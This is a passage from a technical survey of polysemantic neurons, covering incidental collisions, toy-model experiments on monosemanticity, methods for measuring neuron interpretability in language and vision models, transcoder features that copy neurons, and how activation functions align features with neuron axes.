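If the two weights have the same sign, the features overlap positively, the loss penalises this, and at least one weight soon drops to zero. If the signs are opposite, the features share the neuron as the $+1/-1$ pair shared its line, and the output ReLU removes the interference. About half of all collisions are harmless in this way, which gives roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons.

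With 256 features there are 32,640 pairs, so a layer of 256 neurons should end up with about 64 polysemantic ones. A layer of 4,096, which has sixteen neurons for every feature, should still have about four. The group's experiments over this range agreed well with the formula. The expected number falls to one only at about 16,000 neurons. The birthday problem uses the same arithmetic. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, so 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday.

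The same scaling appears in a theorem about sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that with at least $n^2$ neurons, random initialisation very probably gives each of $n$ features a different neuron focused on it alone.

Nothing in the toy model's loss reverses a harmless collision once it has happened. The shared neuron reconstructs both features perfectly, and the L1 penalty is the same as for two separate neurons. This holds only if the two features never occur together, since they would cancel on a shared neuron. In the discussion under the preliminary report, a commenter predicted that the mixing would mostly disappear if features co-occurred often enough. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice, but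 agreed that someone should test the prediction. The pressure to separate rare features would be weak, because they would rarely cancel. Also, a weight that has reached zero becomes nonzero again only if the gradient from the rest of the loss outweighs the gradient from the L1 penalty.

It is less clear that the mechanism carries over to an ordinary MLP layer. A ReLU neuron has no negative outputs, so two features can't share it by taking opposite signs. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that two features might still share a neuron if they never appear in the same context and the rest of the network can use context to tell them apart. L1 penalties on activations are also uncommon in practice, but Lecomte and colleagues find that noise in the neurons can cause incidental polysemanticity too.

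### When most solutions are mixed

Polysemantic neurons may also be common because most arrangements that work contain them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 neurons on a formula with 16 true-or-false inputs. The inputs form eight pairs, and the formula is true if both inputs in at least one pair are true. Eight neurons would be enough, because one neuron can detect each pair. For example, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_3 + x_{11} - 1)$ fires only when inputs 3 and 11 are both true.

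The trained network used several neurons for each pair, and these sets overlapped. Six neurons responded to inputs 3 and 11, and two of these were also among the four that responded to inputs 9 and 13. Neuron 4 responded to four pairs. A neuron that responds to several pairs also fires for some wrong combinations, such as inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs. But inputs 3 and 4 share only two neurons, compared with six for inputs 3 and 11, and neurons with negative output weights cancel much of the false signal that remains.

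Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber clean ones. By a rough count, there are about 500 million ways to assign eight pairs to eight different neurons out of 16, but about $10^{29}$ ways to give each pair any five of them. Many of the overlapping assignments would not work, and a large number of solutions does not guarantee that training will reach one, so this explanation remains a conjecture. Mixing may also do unusually little harm in this task, since the output depends only on whether some pair is on, not on which one.

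### Same loss, different neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compared the solutions that training finds under different settings. Their data has 512 features. In the standard version, each feature is active with probability $p = 1/64$, at a random strength between 0 and 1, so an input has eight active features on average. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 values into 64 numbers. The network passes these numbers through one layer of neurons, usually 1,024 with ReLU activations, and has to output the original 512 values. Features therefore outnumber the input dimensions eight to one, but there are two neurons for every feature.

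Since the features are known, one can activate them one at a time and record each neuron's response. If $h_i(F_j)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when feature $j$ alone is present at full strength, the neuron's monosemanticity is

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\, h_i(F_j))},$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator for neurons that never fire. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to four scores 0.25. Jermyn and colleagues count a neuron as monosemantic if $r_i > 0.999$, a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary.

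Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each gradient step) reached almost the same loss but had very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these fired for more than half of the features. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what algorithm the polysemantic neurons implement. They suspect that no path of equal loss connects the two kinds of solution. If there were one, the number of monosemantic neurons should have kept drifting after the loss levelled off.

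### Why the clean neurons have negative biases

In these networks the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones slightly positive biases. The compression explains the negative biases. A neuron that detects one feature from 64 numbers also picks up interference from whatever other features are active. If the features' directions are random and of length 1, eight other active features typically add or subtract about 0.2. Any particular feature is absent from 63 inputs out of 64, so a weak signal is far more likely to be interference than the feature itself. A negative bias keeps the neuron from responding to weak signals.

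Accordingly, the neurons in one trained network output zero until the feature's strength reached about 0.4. In another network, whose features were four times rarer and so interfered less, the cut-off was about 0.3. Above the cut-off, the output rises towards the true value but stays a little below it, because the signal could still be false. One ReLU neuron allows only one bend in this curve. When a feature has two monosemantic neurons, the second adds another bend, so the output rises steeply through the uncertain middle range and then follows the true value closely.

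This suggested a way to steer training. Jermyn and colleagues started every bias near $-1$, low enough that no neuron fired. A layer in which no neuron fires gets no gradient, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way had mostly clean representations at every learning rate tested, and their loss was no worse. The exact starting value mattered little as long as it was below about $-\sqrt{p}$, which is $-\tfrac18$ here. A neuron's input at the start of training has roughly this magnitude. The method also worked when some features were much more common than others, and with GeLU neurons if the starting value was close to $-1$.

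An L1 penalty on the activations did about as well at its best setting. In the collision model, the same kind of penalty also concentrates each feature in one neuron, though some neurons end up with two features. Without the penalty, every neuron would be mixed. Unlike the initial bias, which only changes which solution training reaches, the L1 penalty changes which solutions have the lowest total loss, so too strong a penalty harms performance.

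### What extra neurons bring

Widening the layer lowered the loss until there were about as many neurons as features. Beyond that point the loss barely changed, and extra neurons mainly increased the number of monosemantic ones. But the proportion of neurons that were monosemantic was highest at one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues think longer training might have raised this proportion in the widest networks.

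The negative initial bias made no visible difference to the loss in layers with 128 neurons or fewer. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss than those trained from a zero bias, and with more than 512 they had a slightly lower loss. A large share of neurons could therefore become monosemantic even before there were enough for every feature, sometimes without increasing the loss.

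Extra neurons also require more computation. To offset this, the researchers tried removing most of the connections at random, but even moderate removal raised the loss so much that a narrower, fully connected layer was better for the same amount of computation.

Some polysemantic neurons remained even in the cleanest networks, and their number followed the size of the input. There were 33 for 32 input dimensions, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128. Together they add a small amount to every output, in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. This corrects the monosemantic neurons, which output exactly zero for weak signals when the best estimate is slightly above zero. The mixing is there to make this correction and isn't caused by a shortage of neurons. A linear map that reads 64 numbers needs only about 64 neurons, which explains the count to within one or two. Positive biases keep these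 neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear, so their weights don't have to align with individual features.

### Where the method fails

The clean solutions disappear when too many features are active at once. The number of monosemantic neurons began to fall at about 16 active features per input, a quarter of the number of input dimensions, and declined gradually until almost none remained at 128. According to compressed sensing theory, which concerns recovering sparse signals from few measurements, exact recovery is possible only if the number of measurements exceeds the number of active features by a large enough factor. When too many features are active for exact recovery, the network can only approximate them, and it does so with highly polysemantic neurons.

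Sparsity had the opposite effect in Elhage and colleagues' superposition experiments, where neurons were scarce and rare features could share them with little interference. In the sparsest case, each feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons. Jermyn and colleagues' networks have plenty of neurons, and rarity makes it possible to detect each feature separately in an input that contains many features.

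A negative initial bias was less reliable on a harder task, in which the network had to output the absolute values of features that could be negative. Although the more monosemantic solutions had lower loss on this task, several networks that started from a bias of $-1$ still became largely polysemantic. This was probably because the task takes longer to learn, so the biases rose out of the useful range before the network had learned the features. Slowing the decay of the bias or raising the learning rate fixed the problem. Very rare features caused the same difficulty. Jermyn and colleagues propose a penalty that pulls the biases towards a negative value throughout training, and had encouraging early results with it.

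They also tried SoLU, the softmax linear unit, but it behaved so differently from ReLU and GeLU that they stopped without clear results. These experiments give no evidence on whether the bias method would add anything to an activation function designed to reduce mixing.

### Features that occur together

Correlations in the data can also lead a network to combine features. Suppose two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. A linear network that stores only their sum still recovers 95 per cent of their total variance, with half the squared weight it would need to store both. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, favours storing only the sum when it is applied to the whole network.

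Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this kind of sharing in an autoencoder trained to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Interference between related words often helped, for example when "December" raised the estimate for "Christmas". The network reconstructed "Beatles" better in context than alone in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained it. Words of similar meaning had similar directions when the hidden layer had 200 dimensions. This clustering weakened at 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored it.

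These layers were all far narrower than the vocabulary. In a smaller test with twelve correlated features and no weight decay, the overlap vanished once there were twelve dimensions. Correlation alone therefore seems unlikely to cause mixing when dimensions are plentiful, though weight decay might preserve some overlap. The hidden layers also had no activation function, so the results apply to directions and not to individual neurons. A neuron that combined "Christmas" with "December" would hardly count as polysemantic, because the two are related, so this kind of correlation does little to explain a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

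Correlation can also have the opposite effect. In the experiments of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), features correlated in pairs ended up at right angles, which prevents them from interfering. Those networks were trained to classify their inputs rather than reconstruct them, which may explain the difference. For sparse autoencoders, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that mixing depends on how often two features are active together, not on their correlation. Two independent features that are each active in 80 per cent of inputs are uncorrelated but occur together in 64 per cent of them, while two very rare features that always appear together are perfectly correlated but seldom co-occur.

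### Telling accident from scarcity

The cause of mixing determines which remedies can work. Adding neurons fixes a shortage once there is one neuron for every feature, so a million features need a million neurons. Collisions, however, persist until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. By the $n^2/4m$ formula, a million features need about 250 billion neurons to bring the expected number of mixed neurons down to one.

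Collisions should be easier to remove by changing how the network trains. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a mixed neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, which keeps the layer's output the same. Training then continues after a little noise is added to the copies' incoming weights, and each copy might specialise in one feature. The paper does not test this, and success would not prove that the mixing was accidental, because the procedure also adds a neuron.

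Diagnosing the cause of mixing in a trained network is difficult. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition would separate out features that are merely rotated away from the neurons. It would not identify a collision, in which two features point in opposite directions along one axis, because the same arrangement can occur when dimensions are scarce. Retraining from new random weights would help only partly. Pairings that recur across runs would suggest a cause in the data, but uncorrelated features can land at different angles in each run whether or not neurons are scarce.

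If the mixing is accidental, a change to the architecture or the training could in principle remove it without reducing performance, unless mixed neurons lower the training loss. If the cause is a shortage of neurons, a layer of the same width would have to leave out some features for all its neurons to be monosemantic.

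## How polysemanticity is measured, and how common it is

In a toy network, the experimenter knows the features and can activate them one at a time, which is how Jermyn and colleagues computed their ratio $r_i$. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so tests there have to start from the inputs that make a neuron fire, and the results depend a good deal on which of those inputs the tests use.

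### Reading a neuron's examples

The simplest test is to run many texts or images through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and examine the inputs with the highest values. This exposes some polysemantic neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* lists two more from ResNet50, one that fires for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and one that fires for hedge mazes and toy terriers. A list with a single theme is weaker evidence that a neuron has only one meaning, because the top twenty examples can be a tiny part of what the neuron responds to.

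Consider an invented neuron that fires on 10,000 tokens out of a million:

| Activation | Average | Tokens | In contracts | In recipes | In football reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 8 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 5 | 900 | 540 | 270 | 90 |
| below 4 | 1 | 9,000 | 900 | 4,500 | 3,600 |

The 100 strongest examples all come from contracts. For a broader sample, one can sort all 10,000 tokens by activation, divide the list into ten equal parts and draw one token from each. On average, this sample contains one or two tokens from contracts, about five from recipes and about four from football reports. Contracts account for 32 per cent of the total activation and recipes for 40 per cent.

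Neither sample shows how later layers use the neuron's activations, which determines what the neuron does in the network. If later layers respond only to activations above 8, the neuron is in effect a contract detector. If they use activations of every size, recipes account for more of its effect than contracts do.

Weak activations are also less specific in units that researchers regard as clean. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They picked four features with obvious meanings and had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating passages for each, from 0 (irrelevant to the feature's description) to 3 (a clean match). Strongly activating passages matched the descriptions well, but the match worsened as activations weakened. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge seems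 to fire weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. This might be interference, or it might encode the model's confidence that the bridge is relevant. Either way, a neuron's weak activations mean little unless they are compared with those of an alternative unit.

### Descriptions that predict activations

In automated interpretability, or AutoInterp, a language model receives text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of the neuron. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, receives only the description and some new text, and predicts where the neuron will fire. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

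Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Few of the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations well. A year later, Templeton and colleagues applied a similar procedure to 100 random neurons and 100 random autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the features scored significantly higher on average. Reading 50 of each by hand gave the same impression, as the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of them weren't copies of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes neurons as often polysemantic, a view that such results support.

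An AutoInterp score can be high for a polysemantic neuron and low for a monosemantic one. The description "contracts, recipes and football reports" might predict the invented neuron's activations well, even though the neuron responds to unrelated topics. A monosemantic neuron gets a low score if the describing model fails to identify the pattern.

The second error is easy to find. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses existing descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each ranked best of twenty candidates using a model trained to predict activations. Llama's MLP layers are gated, so a neuron can output positive or negative values, and each sign has its own description. The description for the negative side of neuron 12056 in layer 19 mentions direct references to objects or concepts. When the researchers read the examples themselves,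 they found that the neuron's negative activations occur on plural subjects in English, such as "they" and "the most common types".

### Sorting tests

A sorting test does not require a description of the unit being tested. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it to assign a further excerpt to the right unit. Guessing would be right half the time. They ran 500 trials per setting on neurons in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and on the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a wide, sparse replacement trained to imitate an MLP layer's input-output behaviour, so its features are the natural alternative to that layer's neurons.

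Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the excerpts that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from ten equal slices of the activation range, as in the broader sample above. We would expect this pattern from the example of the invented neuron. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether neurons are interpretable merely because they sampled differently.

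The test measures how easily a judge can tell two units apart, which isn't quite the same as whether each has one meaning. A neuron with two or three topics could still pass, because ten excerpts about contracts and recipes are easy to distinguish from ten about the weather. The drop under broad sampling therefore suggests that neurons are less coherent than that, with many topics each, for example, or activations with no visible theme.

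### Counting shared units

Overlap statistics start from labelled concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and calculated what share appeared in every list. For four parts of speech, this share was around 38 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 18 per cent in a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features.

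Two problems make such figures hard to interpret. First, a neuron that responds only to football would count as shared between parts of speech, because it fires on both nouns and verbs. Second, a neuron that is always active has a high average activation for every concept. Arora and colleagues removed 12 such neurons by hand from the circuits they traced, because those neurons appeared in every dataset.

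Fereidouni and colleagues also consider overlap too coarse, for a different reason. A unit might sit near 2 for sports news and near 5 for business news, so that its value reveals the topic even though it is active for both. Their alternative compares the whole distribution of activations $P_i$ for each of $k$ concepts:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac1k\sum_i H(P_i)}{\log_2 k}},$$

where $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. On four-way news topics, the average rose from 0.366 for the model's own units to 0.650 for the autoencoder.

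The score assigns $D = 1$ to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept, which biases it toward features that fire only a handful of times and can meet that condition by chance. A unit with separate activation levels for sports and business still responds to both, so calling it monosemantic is a loose use of the term. The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the comparison shows what autoencoders add there but isn't direct evidence about MLP neurons.

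### An index for vision networks

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to put a number on how clearly a neuron's examples split into separate groups. For each channel of ResNet-50 (a neuron applied at every position in the image), they collected the 50 image patches that activate it most. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, turned each patch into a vector, and a standard algorithm sorted the vectors into two to five clusters. Three scores follow:

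- $S$ measures how compact and well separated the clusters are.
- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters follow the class labels of the source images.
- $D$ measures how much better each cluster matches its best text label than its second best.

Even meaningless data would give scores above zero, so Gupta and Kumar recompute each score on 20 randomised versions of the data. They count how many standard deviations the real score lies above the random average, then map the result to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means chance. The index is the product of the three resulting values, so a neuron at chance on all of them gets $0.5^3 = 0.125$. The top patches of one high-scoring channel divide almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage. A channel that fires consistently for dog faces scores lower.

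Comparing a score with chance is a good idea, and the language-model tests mostly don't do it, but one of the three comparisons doesn't seem to work. For $S$, the randomised data are the same vectors after a random rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged, so the clusters should be exactly as compact as before. It is hard to see how this could produce the near-perfect separation between real and randomised data that the paper reports for $S$.

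The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produces a ranking that correlates with the original at only about 0.42, and swapping the text model changes $D$ substantially. The index was higher in the last stage of the network than in the one before, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as more polysemanticity in deeper layers. But $Q$ and $D$ are higher when clusters match class labels and have obvious names, and deeper layers might have more of these clusters. Gupta and Kumar also acknowledge that an index built on the top 50 patches can miss mixing at moderate activations.

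One of their experiments does test cause and effect. For each of ten high-scoring neurons, they pasted new patches over the spot in an image that activated the neuron most. Patches from the same cluster raised the activation, but patches from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. This is odd, since a neuron with two meanings ought to respond to both.

### Circuits made of neurons

Another approach is to check whether neurons are useful for explaining a model's behaviour, whatever else they respond to. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. If every neuron responded to a mix of unrelated things, a circuit made of neurons would probably need a great many of them to account for even a simple behaviour.

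Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", and harder versions put another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure $m$ is how far the model's raw score for the correct verb form exceeds its score for the wrong one. To evaluate a circuit $C$, they fix every unit outside it at its average activation and calculate

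$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means that all units are fixed at their averages. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the fully averaged one by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit switched off and everything else left on. It should be close to 0, since otherwise something outside the circuit can do the same job.

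About 200 neurons had near-perfect scores on both measures. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, so this is fewer than one neuron in 2,000. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

Earlier circuit studies found neurons much worse than learned features, largely because their neuron baseline used the MLP layer's output, $y = W_{\text{out}}h$, instead of the activations $h$. The down-projection matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ adds each neuron's activation to $y$ along a direction that generally involves all 4,096 output coordinates. A change in one neuron therefore appears as thousands of small changes in $y$, and a circuit made of output coordinates needs many of them to capture it. The output also has no privileged basis. Measuring $h$ instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

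The rest of the improvement came from a better way of choosing neurons. The usual method estimates a neuron's importance by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs, which is slow and noisy. Arora and colleagues instead freeze the model's nonlinearities at their current values, so one gradient calculation gives the estimate. They then evaluate the resulting circuit on the original model, without the freezing.

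A second experiment used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Tracing the Dallas question gave 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. A single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions.

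Still, a small circuit doesn't require monosemantic neurons. The agreement sentences all follow a few templates, so a neuron that tracks plural nouns in them could also respond to something unrelated in a recipe or a computer program without affecting the result. The experiment shows that the neurons have identifiable functions in a given context.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski approached the same question from the side of the learned features. They compared the weights of features in 13 published transcoders, for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with the weights of the original neurons. A gated neuron computes $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g) \approx g$, and the input direction to which the neuron is most sensitive is about

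$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

If $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, this points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Each neuron therefore has two input directions, one for each sign of its output, and each sign is treated as a separate unit. A transcoder feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

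In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9 per cent of features pass the 0.6 threshold, but they account for 64 per cent of all feature activations because they fire far more often than the rest. For the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, the figures are 37 and 83 per cent. At the stricter threshold of 0.7, the share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model, ranges from 14 to 59 per cent and is above half for seven of the 13 transcoders. Neuron features are generally less common in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this may be because early neurons are more mixed.

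The neuron features also account for much of the model's important computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone match the layer's local behaviour (how its output shifts when its input changes slightly) as well as the whole transcoder does, while the remaining features hardly match it.

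Another check is to train a transcoder twice from different random weights, since a feature that reflects the model should reappear. With a top-k transcoder of 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. But the result depends on the training method. A transcoder with a different activation function, JumpReLU, had 67,000 recurring features. At most 13,000 of these could be neuron features, and nobody has explained the rest.

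These findings conflict less than they seem to with the low correlations that Templeton and colleagues found. Their autoencoder read the residual stream halfway through the model, where many layers have contributed, whereas a transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. A transcoder's copy of a neuron can also be polysemantic, so being copied doesn't prove that a neuron responds to only one concept. For example, one neuron that is active when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" responds to both "red" and "transparent", and so does its copy in a published transcoder. The copies do tend to be more selective, firing about a third as often as their neurons.

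The same example shows how mixed neurons can carry a clean concept together. Two others are active, one for colour words in general and one for similar-sounding tokens such as "ted", "teddy" and "red". The only thing that all three have in common is "red", much as Hinton and colleagues' word-set units combined to pick out a meaning. A transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves has features that fire most strongly only on "red", and the output direction of one is close to a weighted sum of four neurons:

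$$0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}.$$

The first two are the red-and-transparent neuron and the colour neuron. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone.

Single neurons do worst at detecting specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and chose the single neuron or transcoder feature in the first six layers that best detected each one. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0 per cent for the chosen neuron. But a classifier using eight neurons detected the pairs almost perfectly, so the information is spread over several neurons. The transcoder's advantage varies a lot with training. For Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder scored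 21.7 per cent and another 2.6 per cent.

### One word with two meanings

Some apparent mixing comes from the test inputs, as with the neurons that detect the word "bank" in either sense. To see how much this matters, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compares the neurons active on pairs of sentences of four kinds, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
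|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

Activations consistently overlapped more when inputs shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity of activations was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for two words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, the gap narrowed with depth, as expected if later layers distinguish between the word's meanings.

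Among GPT-2 neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activate them share a word. Ordinary text would give a lower figure, because the researchers built their dataset from ambiguous words. When they corrected the score for shared words, only 6.5 per cent of flagged neurons in one layer, and 10.4 per cent on average across layers, no longer counted as polysemantic. They call this a conservative lower bound, since the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors of each word. Even so, most flagged neurons seem to be polysemantic for reasons other than shared words.

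The label "word form" can also be applied too broadly. The study cites an autoencoder feature in GPT-2 that responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, among them "foot", "church" and "dance", and treats it as encoding lexical form. But a feature that fires for so many words, and on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, is not detecting any one of them.

### How mixed are ordinary neurons?

None of this gives a percentage of neurons that are polysemantic, and any such figure would depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest keeping about the 64 strongest signed neurons per token. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B that they studied most, each signed neuron is then active on about one token in 320. With a trained linear correction, the strongest neurons reproduce the model's predictions better than transcoders do, although they reconstruct the layer's output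 less accurately. Much of what the model uses therefore seems to lie in strong activations, where neurons look least polysemantic.

But neurons begin to mix topics not far below their strongest activations. For 50 random neurons in that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski took up to 4,096 of the strongest activations from a million tokens, about one token in 244, and divided each neuron's examples into 16 clusters. When a language model was shown examples from two clusters of the same neuron, it assigned a new example to the correct cluster 93 per cent of the time. Some of those clusters are probably related, as "transparent" and "visible" are, so counting clusters overstates the number of separate meanings. Still, the result suggests that many neurons respond to several recognisable topics even among fairly strong activations.

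Ordinary neurons, at least in later layers, probably have mixed meanings but can still often be interpreted. Many represent one main concept when strongly active and others when weakly active, and the neurons active alongside them often show which concept applies. Early layers and very specific concepts are harder to interpret this way. The older studies were right that a random neuron usually has more than one meaning, but neurons may still be useful for tracing what a model does.

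This also means that architectures meant to reduce mixing need to be tested on more than top examples. If ordinary neurons already seem to respond mostly to one thing at their strongest activations, a test based on top examples, like the blinded ratings of SoLU neurons, doesn't show whether a new activation function removed the other meanings or only moved them to weaker activations.

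## How an activation function ties features to neurons

The activation function is the only part of an MLP layer that treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions, and it makes some directions more useful than others. It is therefore the natural place to try to reduce the mixing of features within neurons.

Suppose that feature A is present at strength 1 and feature B is absent, but interference gives B a reading of −0.3. If each feature has its own neuron, ReLU turns $(1, -0.3)$ into $(1, 0)$ and the error is gone. Now rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of a layer with two neurons. The activations before the ReLU become

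$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1.3,\; 0.7) \approx (0.92,\; 0.49).$$

Both numbers are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and reading B still gives −0.3. A later layer could correct this error, which doesn't occur in the aligned version.

In the paper on softmax linear units, Elhage and colleagues say that activation functions create an incentive for features to align with neurons, but that the gains from superposition can outweigh it. ReLU and GeLU already create this incentive, yet polysemantic neurons are common in networks that use them. If activation functions do cause alignment, a different one might create a stronger incentive.

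### Moving the axes

If neurons are special only because the activation function acts along their axes, then a function that acts along other directions should move the alignment there. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with tanh, an S-shaped function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. One can apply tanh along any chosen set of directions $b_1, b_2, \dots$ by projecting the activation vector onto each, squashing the result and adding everything up. In outline,

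$$f(x) = \sum_i \tanh(x \cdot b_i)\, b_i .$$

When the $b_i$ are the neurons' own axes, this is ordinary tanh.

The main example is a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, in this case images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its middle layer has 24 neurons, and tanh acts along 48 directions that seldom coincide with a neuron's axis. The optimiser, normalisation, weight penalties and random starting weights can also favour certain axes, so Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum, starting weights with no preferred direction, and no normalisation or penalties. No activation function came before the point of measurement, so any alignment had to come from the learned weights, not from tanh bending the vectors towards its own directions.

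To measure alignment, Bird swept a cone, extending about 26 degrees from its centre, through the space of activations. The cone starts along one of the chosen directions and turns through a full circle in the plane that contains this direction and a second one. The 48 directions give 1,128 such planes. At each angle, Bird counted the share of test images whose activation vectors fell inside the cone. In 24 dimensions, the cone covers less than a billionth of all directions, so evenly scattered vectors would almost never fall inside it.

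Before training, the counts were very low. After training, they rose and fell as the cone turned, peaking where it pointed along the chosen directions. In some planes the counts varied by up to around 90 per cent of the dataset, while in many others they barely varied. The vectors did not align with the neurons' axes. Bird found the same general pattern in all the models tested, which included autoencoders for CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs.

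Moving the activation function's axes moved the alignment, which is good evidence that the function can determine where representations align. It is weaker evidence about whether each direction has a single meaning. If 90 per cent of the MNIST images lie near one direction, that direction must be common to nearly all ten digits. Bird suggests that the vectors may cluster around only some of the chosen directions and have a constant offset along the others. Finding out what a direction represents requires first dividing the data into meaningful categories. Bird also did this and found some "grandmother neurons", which respond to a single recognisable concept.

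### Removing the axes

Moving the axes doesn't show what happens without any. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared ordinary tanh with a version that treats all directions alike:

$$f_{\text{ordinary}}(x) = \bigl(\tanh x_1, \dots, \tanh x_n\bigr), \qquad f_{\text{symmetric}}(x) = \tanh(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

The symmetric version changes a vector's length but not its direction. It matches ordinary tanh on vectors that lie along one neuron's axis, so both shrink a vector of length 2 to length 0.96. If that vector instead lies halfway between two axes, the symmetric version still shrinks it to 0.96, but ordinary tanh reduces its two coordinates from 1.41 to 0.89 each, which gives a length of 1.26. Ordinary tanh therefore treats the diagonal differently from the axis, and training can exploit that difference.

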